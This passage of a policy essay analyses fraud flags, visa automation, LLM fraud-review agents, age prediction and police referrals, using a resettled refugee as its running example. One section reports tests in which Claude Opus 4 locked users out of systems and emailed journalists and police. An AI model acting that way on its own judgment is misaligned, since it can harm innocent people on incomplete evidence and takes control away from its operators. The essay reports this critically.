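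If a check costs £10, *H* and *B* are both £500, and the failure rates are 80% and 5%, the agency should check people whose probability of fraud is between 8% and 81%. A familiar person with a match has a 29% probability of fraud, so the check is worth making. Paying such people without a check would cost an average of £145 each, and checking them first reduces this to £57.

An unfamiliar person with a match has a probability of 3.9%, and the agency should pay her without a check. Even if she failed the check, her probability would rise to 40%, below the 50% required for a refusal, so the agency would still pay her and would have wasted £10. If 40% of innocent people like her fail, the lower limit for checking rises to 35%. Larger sums don't change the limit much, because an honest person also loses more when the agency refuses a larger benefit. If both losses are £5,000 and 5% of innocent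 people fail, the lower limit is still 6%.

### Release, hold or pay provisionally

While a check is under way, the agency can pay as normal, hold the money or pay provisionally, for example by releasing part of the money now. The British rule that officers treat arrivals as children when their age is in doubt also grants a benefit provisionally.

Suppose the agency holds £500 payments to 1,000 unfamiliar people it has flagged. At best it keeps £19,600 from 39 fraudsters, and it makes 961 honest people wait. The hold is worthwhile only if waiting harms them by less than about £20 each. A missed rent payment could easily do more harm than that. For familiar people the limit is £204, so a short hold is easier to defend. If the agency paid a quarter of the money at once, it would risk only a quarter of the loss, and honest people would have some money to live on.

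In 2025, Britain's tax authority, HMRC, suspended people's Child Benefit before checking whether they had a UK job. HMRC pays the benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK, and uses Home Office travel records to find claimants who have moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a 2024 pilot in which experienced staff first looked for evidence of a UK job in payroll records, which removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. In the full exercise in 2025, HMRC had to use temporary staff, thought the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end. It suspended payments to 23,794 claimants and then asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. Those who had travelled to other European countries, probably the majority, received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

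HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told a parliamentary committee in September that about 14,400 of these claimants were eligible and 9,300 (39%) were not. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 were eligible. HMRC had only flight data, so a family that flew out of Belfast, flew back to Dublin and drove home across the border seemed never to have returned.

Payroll records don't have that gap. HMRC restored 5,327 payments when it finally ran a simplified payroll check. Self-employed people aren't in those records, though, so the lack of a payroll record is no reason to think they have left. HMRC also asked for return tickets, but some people had matched because they booked a trip and cancelled it, so they had no return journey to prove.

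Asking first would have cost little. At current rates, four weeks of Child Benefit for 9,300 families of average size comes to about £1.5 million, less than 3% of the £60 million that HMRC says the exercise saved. HMRC could also have tried to recover the £1.5 million later.

Since March 2026, HMRC has given people a month to respond before it suspends anything. It again checks payroll records first and has added ferry and rail data. By late July it had closed about 650 of almost 4,100 new cases, and nearly half of the claimants in those closed cases were ineligible. That share may rise, because eligible people tend to settle their cases sooner. In the first exercise, only 8% of the claimants whose cases HMRC had closed by November were ineligible.

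### Deadlines, corrections and repeated flags

The agency should have to meet a deadline, as the claimant does. About 1,000 of the people HMRC eventually found eligible still had open cases at the end of December 2025, roughly two months or more after it suspended their payments. HMRC couldn't tell the National Audit Office how long it took on average to restore payments. If a hold lapsed after 14 days unless staff found new evidence, honest claimants would be paid again even during a backlog, and the agency would bear the cost.

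Failure to reply is also weak evidence. HMRC ended payments to people who didn't answer its letters. Someone who doesn't answer may have moved to Spain and have nothing useful to say, but they may also be a newcomer who has changed address or can't read the letter. An agency can try a phone call or a text before it draws a conclusion from the lack of a reply.

Clearing a person doesn't remove whatever caused the match. The refugee's records will still be missing next year. If the system flags her every year for five years, an agency that treated each match as new evidence would double the odds each time and reach a 40% probability of fraud. Her file contains nothing new, so the figure should still be 3.9%, or much less if a caseworker has verified her story.

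The agency should therefore record why it cleared her and ignore the same trigger until something relevant changes. The exemption shouldn't be permanent, because a person who is honest this year may cheat later. HMRC wants to search further back in the travel records, and Marks says HMRC's proposals include steps to avoid investigating people again for the same risk.

If the match came from an error, such as a travel record attached to the wrong person, the agency should correct the original record and tell everyone who received a copy. Alvi Choudhury's wrongful arrest began with a photograph that police had kept after an earlier mistake.

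### Automation that can approve but not refuse

Some agencies let software make a decision only when it favours the person. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, began using software to sort visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018 and extended it to applications from all countries in 2022. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), none of its automated systems can refuse an application or recommend a refusal.

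The visa software identifies routine applications, such as some from people whom Canada has approved in the past ten years, and approves the eligibility part. An officer then checks for security and criminal concerns and makes the final decision. Officers fully assess all other applications. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that the software makes the eligibility assessment of simple files 87% faster. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two other tools that can give final approval, one for electronic travel authorizations and one for emergency travel from Ukraine. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reports that similar automation has assessed more than 7 million applications.

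This design protects applicants unlike any the software has seen from the worst mistake, which is being refused by the software. They only miss out on faster processing. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), which covers similar tools for work permits, IRCC concluded that tools that only approve people cause no negative impacts themselves.

That conclusion leaves out the effect on waiting times. Everyone's wait gets shorter if officers spend the time they save on harder applications, but people without the shortcut may wait longer than before if the department cuts staff instead. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the official assessment of the visa tool with applicants' posts on Reddit. The department had rated the tool's overall impact as moderate and its impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Applicants described job offers that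 wouldn't stay open, and one pregnant woman wanted her parents with her before she gave birth. The applicants couldn't tell whether software had affected their cases, so their posts show how much a delay or refusal can hurt but not whether the tool caused it.

The conclusion also leaves out what officers may infer when the software doesn't approve someone. Suppose 10% of applicants are ineligible, and the software approves 60% of eligible applicants and 10% of ineligible ones. Out of 1,000 applicants, 360 eligible and 90 ineligible people remain unapproved, so the ineligible share doubles to 20%. Officers are therefore right to be more suspicious of unapproved applicants in general. But if the software never approves people from some rarely seen group, the lack of approval is no evidence against them, and the ineligible share among them is still 10%.

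IRCC trains officers not to treat a missing approval as a reason to refuse. For visitor records, which let people extend a stay in Canada, officers approve most of the applications that the tool doesn't, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show what happens to small groups. The information officers receive also varies. Das and colleagues report that visa officers don't receive the software's analysis, while officers who handle work permits get a spreadsheet with the result for each application.

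Hiding the result may not be enough, because an officer who has to assess a file's eligibility can guess that the software didn't approve it. IRCC also has people fully review some of the visa applications that the software approves. It does this to catch faulty approvals, but it also makes the officer's guess less reliable. Britain's random sample of low-risk requests for benefit advances has a similar effect.

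Applicants have little chance to find out whether any of this works. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, immigration lawyers said that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the software sorted their applications, and that the records they can obtain include no simple note of it. One lawyer cited internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary residence application, which would leave hardly any time to understand an unfamiliar person's circumstances.

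Canada also has a tool that can count against applicants. It finds patterns in cases where officers confirmed fraud, and the department uses these patterns to choose applications for further verification. The officers who decide applications don't receive the tool's output directly, so a match should lead only to a document check. However, the tool could keep sending the same groups for checks because fraud is confirmed only in cases that officers investigate, a problem known as selective labels.

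### If offenders imitate newcomers

Security officials can object that if unusual people are treated leniently, offenders will learn to look unusual. This objection is serious because, under the calculation above, the agency should pay unfamiliar claimants without a check. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 claimants are unfamiliar and the fraud rate is 2% in both groups, so there are 40 fraudsters among the unfamiliar claimants and 160 among the rest. If 100 of those 160 learn to look unfamiliar, the fraud rate among unfamiliar claimants rises to 6.7%. An unfamiliar claimant who matches then has a 12.5% probability of being a fraudster, which is above the 8% at which a check becomes worthwhile.

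When imitation is likely, an AI system should respond to unfamiliarity by verifying the person rather than clearing them. This makes imitation much less attractive, because a fraudster who looks unusual invites questions that one who looks ordinary may avoid. In Canada's system, fraudsters are tempted to look routine because routine applicants get the shortcut, so random checks of approved applications are at least as important there as checks on unusual ones.

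Verification works only if it is easy for an honest newcomer to pass and hard for an imitator. Anyone can claim to have lost their papers, so if the agency excuses the missing papers and asks for nothing else, it will clear imitators too. A stay in a reception centre is much harder to invent, because the agency can check the claim against the centre's own list of residents.

When HMRC tried to fix its mistakes, it let claimants confirm by phone, without documents, that they still lived in the UK. This may have made the check too easy to pass. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC found 38% of the people it investigated ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot, and thinks the phone option probably lowered the standard of proof. Some of the 14,400 claimants HMRC judged eligible may therefore live abroad. Other changes could explain part of the gap, since the pilot covered one year of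 travel and the full exercise covered five.

Comparing random samples of unfamiliar and familiar people can test whether unusual claimants cheat more, and it can also reveal imitation. In a sample of 100 unfamiliar people, the agency would find five or more frauds about 5% of the time if the fraud rate were still 2%, and about 80% of the time if it had risen to 6.7%.

Checking a small random sample of people can detect imitation without deterring it. Suppose a fraudster gains £500 if he succeeds and pays a £2,000 penalty if he is caught, and verification catches 80% of fraudsters. He should expect to lose money only if his chance of being checked is above 25%. Checking 1% of people at random won't deter him, but checking every match might, if the system flags more than a quarter of fraudsters like him.

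Exempt groups need random checks too. HMRC now exempts Northern Ireland claimants who travelled to Ireland, which spares many honest families. But 82 of the 826 people it investigated in Northern Ireland were ineligible, and a family that moves from Belfast to Dublin and keeps claiming now has less reason to fear being caught. Without a random sample, HMRC may not notice if more families do this.

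Agencies can also keep their rules secret, as IRCC does to protect the immigration system. Secrecy makes imitation harder, but it leaves honest applicants guessing what would help their case. An agency could publish the kinds of evidence that would clear someone, such as confirmation from a reception centre, without revealing what triggers a match. Fraudsters would still have to obtain that evidence.

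## AI agents that investigate or report people

So far, software has produced a flag or a score, and people have mostly decided what to do with it. An agent built on a language model can take over much of that work. It can search records, write to a claimant, explain its conclusion and, if its operator allows it, suspend a payment or contact the police. An agent could write to the resettled refugee's reception centre and read the reply in any major language, which a caseworker with ten minutes per case has no time to do. But it could also reread her incomplete form and argue persuasively that eight missing records point to fraud.

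### An agent that reviewed doubtful payments

Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tested whether such an agent improves on the model whose flags it reviews. The July study used 6.4 million simulated mobile money payments, of which 0.13% were fraudulent. A conventional classifier scored them. The agent, which ran on the language model Llama 3.3 70B, then investigated 60 payments with scores between 0.2 and 0.8, half of them fraudulent. It could look up four things:

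- the details of the payment
- the classifier's score and the main reasons for it
- the other payments linked to the accounts
- how closely the payment resembled known frauds and known honest payments

It had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate", and give written reasons.

The agent classified 39 of the 60 payments correctly (65%). A threshold that flagged any payment with a score of at least 0.5 as fraud classified 43 correctly (72%). They disagreed on eight payments, all of which the threshold flagged and the agent classified as not fraud. Six of the eight were fraudulent.

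The agent's reasons were coherent even when it was wrong. In one case, a large sum went to an account that had been empty and had received money from nine senders. The classifier gave the payment a score of 0.68. The agent called this score the strongest evidence, but cleared the payment because it resembled the closest honest example more than the closest fraudulent one. The payment was fraudulent. A busy reviewer who read only the agent's explanation might easily have accepted it.

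The agent never chose to escalate, so Sharma wrote a rule to do it. The rule sent a case to a human if the agent disagreed with the threshold and the score was either at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. Two cases met these conditions, and the agent had been wrong about both. The other 19 of its 21 mistakes remained, so the agent was right about 67% of the remaining 58 cases. Sharma devised the rule after seeing these cases, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

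Eight disagreements are too few to show that the agent is worse than the threshold. If its reversals were as likely to be right as wrong, at least six of the eight would still be wrong about one time in seven. The sample was also half fraud, while only about 0.18% of all payments with middling scores were fraudulent. The agent wrongly cleared six of the 30 frauds and rightly cleared two of the 30 honest payments. At the same rates, out of 100,000 payments with middling scores, it would wrongly clear 36 frauds and rightly clear about 6,700 honest payments. This estimate is very rough because it rests on two honest payments, but the agent could turn out to be better than the threshold at the actual fraud rate.

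Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and a current model might weigh the evidence better. But it would have no new evidence, because all four tools drew on the data and classifier behind the original score. Sharma cites this as a reason to expect little from agents that only rearrange a model's outputs. A more useful trial would let the agent ask the customer a question.

### Training a model to say "not yet"

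An agent can also learn to defer as one of its possible answers. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, trained a small language model to answer "yes", "no" or "TBD" (to be decided) before another system acts. Most of the training data was pairs of sentences. The answer is "yes" if the first sentence supports the second, "no" if it contradicts the second, and "TBD" if it does neither. For example, a manager who approved one new project may not have approved all of them, so the answer is "TBD".

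The model was right on 83% of 44,597 test pairs. But it answered "yes" or "no" on 2,872 (20%) of the 14,064 pairs where it should have deferred. Its confidence averaged 74% when it wrongly answered "yes" on these pairs, so a moderate confidence threshold would miss many such mistakes.

A confidence threshold still helped. When Chandrasekaran set aside the 10% of cases where the model was least confident, its average score across the three answers rose from 0.83 to 0.86 on the rest. This doesn't show whether learned deferral works better than an ordinary threshold, because Chandrasekaran applied the threshold to a model that had already learned to defer.

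For the refugee, the relevant pair would be "eight of her records are missing" and "she is hiding income". The right answer is "TBD", but nobody knows how often the model would give it, because the tests covered sentences rather than decisions about people. Chandrasekaran notes that each new use needs its own validation.

Larger models have also had trouble with missing information. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko and colleagues gave 20 language models questions with no good answer, such as ones missing a necessary detail. Bigger models were hardly better at declining to answer, and training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average. Those models are now old, so the figure may no longer hold.

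One likely cause is how developers grade models. Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. Sharma's accuracy figure likewise counts "escalate" as a wrong answer. An agency that used this figure to choose an agent would favour one that never escalates.

### Judging the agent and its reviewers together

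*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures the combined reliability of an agent and the people who check its work. In its example, an agent audits hospital records and might have to establish whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The agent can answer "yes" or "no", or reply that data is missing or that the case is medically ambiguous. It also states its confidence, and a clinician reviews the cases where that confidence is below a threshold.

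GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of 750 cases, and Sonnet 5 was right on 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, clinicians had to check 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence probably predicted its mistakes better than GPT-5.4's did.

The reliability of the whole arrangement is

*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*,

where *c* is the share of cases the agent settles alone, *a* is how often it is right about those, and *h* is how often reviewers are right about the rest. Chatrath and colleagues choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it on another. If nobody has measured *h*, they calculate the lowest value at which the arrangement would still meet its target, which an agency can then compare with its reviewers' record.

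A good overall result can hide a bad one for a small group. Suppose an agent is overconfident about unfamiliar people, and reviewers find them hard to judge as well:

| | Familiar people | Unfamiliar people |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the agent settles alone | 70% | 90% |
| Agent is right about those | 80% | 50% |
| Reviewers are right about the rest | 90% | 60% |
| Reliability of the whole arrangement | 83% | 51% |

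If unfamiliar people make up 2% of cases, overall reliability is 82.4%, and the arrangement would meet an 80% target. The framework allows extra conditions, so an agency could require each group to meet the target separately if it had enough verified cases.

### The same file under another name

An agent that reads letters and interview notes learns things about people that a score based on a dozen fields leaves out, such as how they write. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Hofmann and colleagues showed language models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked for judgements about the writers. In a hypothetical murder trial where the models knew nothing else about the defendants, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of those who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard American English. Training with human feedback made models describe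 Black people more favourably when asked directly, but it did not remove the effect of dialect.

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found in 2025 that several leading models treated job candidates fairly in simple tests, but favoured Black and female candidates once they added realistic details about the employer. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, and instructions not to discriminate did not reliably prevent the bias.

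Neither study covered benefit fraud or visas, and newer models may behave differently. An agency would therefore have to test its own agent, for example by submitting the same file under different names or in different dialects.

The test should compare how many searches the agent runs as well as its verdicts, because the agent decides how much to investigate each person. Suppose each search has a 5% chance of finding a harmless mismatch, such as a misspelled street. An agent that runs three searches on an honest person has a 14% chance of finding at least one. If an unusual name prompts it to run 12, the chance is 46%. The agent might weigh every mismatch fairly and still build a stronger case against the person it searched more.

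### When an agent can act on its suspicion

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that in tests, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the police. The tests gave the model evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to a computer and instructions to act boldly. Anthropic warned that such action could be a mistake if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

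In its constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document on how the model should behave, Anthropic tells Claude to basically rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorization, at least for now. Claude can raise concerns with the people it works for or decline to continue. Anthropic's reasons include doubts about Claude's judgement and the harm that mistakes could do.

Scale is another reason for caution. If an agent handled a million honest people's files and wrongly reported one in 10,000, it would send 100 innocent people's names to the police. An operator can prevent this by letting the agent ask for documents or contact a reception centre by itself, but requiring a person's approval for a hold, a refusal or a police report.

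### When OpenAI refers a user to the police

AI companies also apply threat criteria to their own users. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag ChatGPT conversations, and trained staff read them in context. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". dig.watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* (2025) describes a policy of directing suicidal users to professional help instead.

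In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user over violent content but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the user, who was 18, killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that staff had not found "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). She also disclosed that the killer had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the killer's name became public.

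By then OpenAI had loosened its criteria. O'Leary wrote that the new criteria allowed for users who pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and that OpenAI would refer the banned account if it discovered the account today. Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed but got no answer. The date matters because older cases might have met the new criteria. In March the minister asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026).

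The government also threatened a new law. Experts urged caution about it in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, and an opposition politician told The Logic that Canadians shouldn't have to give up civil liberties to be safe online. By April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to OpenAI's protocols and was preparing a report, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

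Families of victims sued OpenAI in California, and British Columbia followed in September. In *B.C. sues OpenAI*, Parminder Kumar Sharma (2026) points out that no court has found that an AI company has a duty to warn the police. If courts do, companies will have a strong reason to report more people, because failing to report an attacker could cost them far more than a mistaken report.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline to compare this with. Even with a baseline, the number of referrals wouldn't show how many were justified. Suppose 2,000 users reach the final stage of review, and 20 of them are planning an attack:

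| | Strict criteria | Looser criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers referred | 8 | 16 |
| Innocent users referred | 12 | 184 |
| Precision | 40% | 8% |

In this invented example, the looser criteria catch eight more attackers but also refer 172 more innocent people to the police. Many people would accept that tradeoff if the police made a polite visit, but fewer would if armed officers broke down doors. OpenAI plans to start publishing safety reports in early 2027. The most useful figures in them would be what the police found after each referral and how often the user turned out to be harmless.

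Looser criteria are also riskier for unusual users. An innocent person rarely names a target, a weapon and a date, so a conversation that contains all three is strong evidence against almost anyone. A general impression of danger depends more on who is writing and who is reading. Suppose the refugee uses ChatGPT to draft her testimony about a massacre. Over several weeks she describes weapons, names militia leaders and admits that she dreams of revenge. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how ChatGPT now looks for cues that build up over time, and her testimony would contain many. The same method could help her if it also detected that she was preparing an asylum claim. A human reviewer who knew about the war would probably understand, but one who didn't might think she was obsessed with killing.

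OpenAI has also added milder responses. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. Wrongly ending a chat or pausing an account does much less harm than a wrong referral to the police, though the refugee could lose access days before her hearing. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to appeal a referral, and a user may not know about a referral until the police arrive.

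US law requires companies to report child abuse images they find. A file that matches a known abuse image is strong evidence whoever the user is, but software that classifies new images can flag an innocent one. The *New York Times* reported in 2022 that Google had flagged photographs a father took to show a doctor his toddler's infection. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account.

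### Adults whom age prediction can't place

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. The model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active and how they use the service. If it isn't confident that someone is an adult, ChatGPT applies its settings for under-18s. An adult can remove these settings by submitting a selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona.

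These settings are becoming stricter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) quotes OpenAI's plan to limit information that could be misused for anyone it predicts is under 18, "even if their chats show no signs of violent intent". An adult security guard misclassified as under 18 might then get less help with an ordinary question about locks.

British border officers also treat people of doubtful age as children, but that default gives those people extra protection. Here, an adult treated as a child loses something, though the loss is usually small and easy to reverse, so the default is reasonable for most adults. It is harder on someone like the refugee. Her account is new, and she writes in simple sentences and asks for help with school exercises because she is learning the language. If she looks young, a selfie may not show that she is an adult, and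 she has no identity document to send instead.

Persona's software could also mistake teenagers for adults. If it overestimated the ages of West African teenagers, as Cognitec's did, some of them could get the adult version by taking a selfie.

Anthropic, which allows only adults to use its Claude app, has a different default. Under its constitution, Claude should adapt if there are signs that a user is a minor, but should not make unfounded assumptions about age from inconclusive evidence. With this default, Claude mistakes fewer unusual adults for minors but probably also fails to identify more children.

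### Imagining everyone who might send the message

Claude usually can't verify who is writing to it, so the constitution advises it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message in a given context and to choose the response that would be best across all of them. Claude should refuse some very dangerous requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. It can grant other requests even if most senders mean harm, because the answer would do little damage.

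This often helps an unusual innocent user. For example, the people who ask how to enter a country without a passport include refugees, their relatives, travellers who have lost their passports and a few smugglers. A system that looked for suspicious people might flag the question, especially if it came in broken English. Explaining asylum rules and emergency travel documents instead helps nearly everyone who asks and gives a smuggler little, and a refugee doesn't have to prove she is honest to get a useful answer.

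The advice works less well if Claude imagines the wrong people. Suppose the account holder of a savings club asks how 20 people can pay into her account each month without the bank freezing it. A full answer does 1 unit of good for each honest person who asks this and leads to 5 units of harm for each money launderer who does. If 900 of 1,000 people asking are honest, answering does 400 units more good than harm. If Claude has read little about savings clubs and imagines that only 700 are honest, answering seems to do 800 units more harm than good, and it refuses. The same gap in training data that makes a fraud model misjudge her could also lead Claude to imagine too few people like her.

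Claude can reduce this risk by looking for a response that doesn't depend much on the proportions of honest account holders and launderers. It could suggest that she tell the bank about the club in advance and keep a signed list of members and payments. That would help an honest account holder but be of little use to a launderer.

Details about a person normally help a system understand them, but they can also leave it with less relevant experience to draw on. After weeks of messages about one war, one village and one militia, very few people could plausibly be the sender, and Claude may know little about any of them.

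The method also gives little guidance on whom to report. A company can send the same careful answer to 1,000 people, but it can't reasonably send the police to all of them just because ten may be dangerous. To report one person, it needs evidence that sets that person apart from the other 999.
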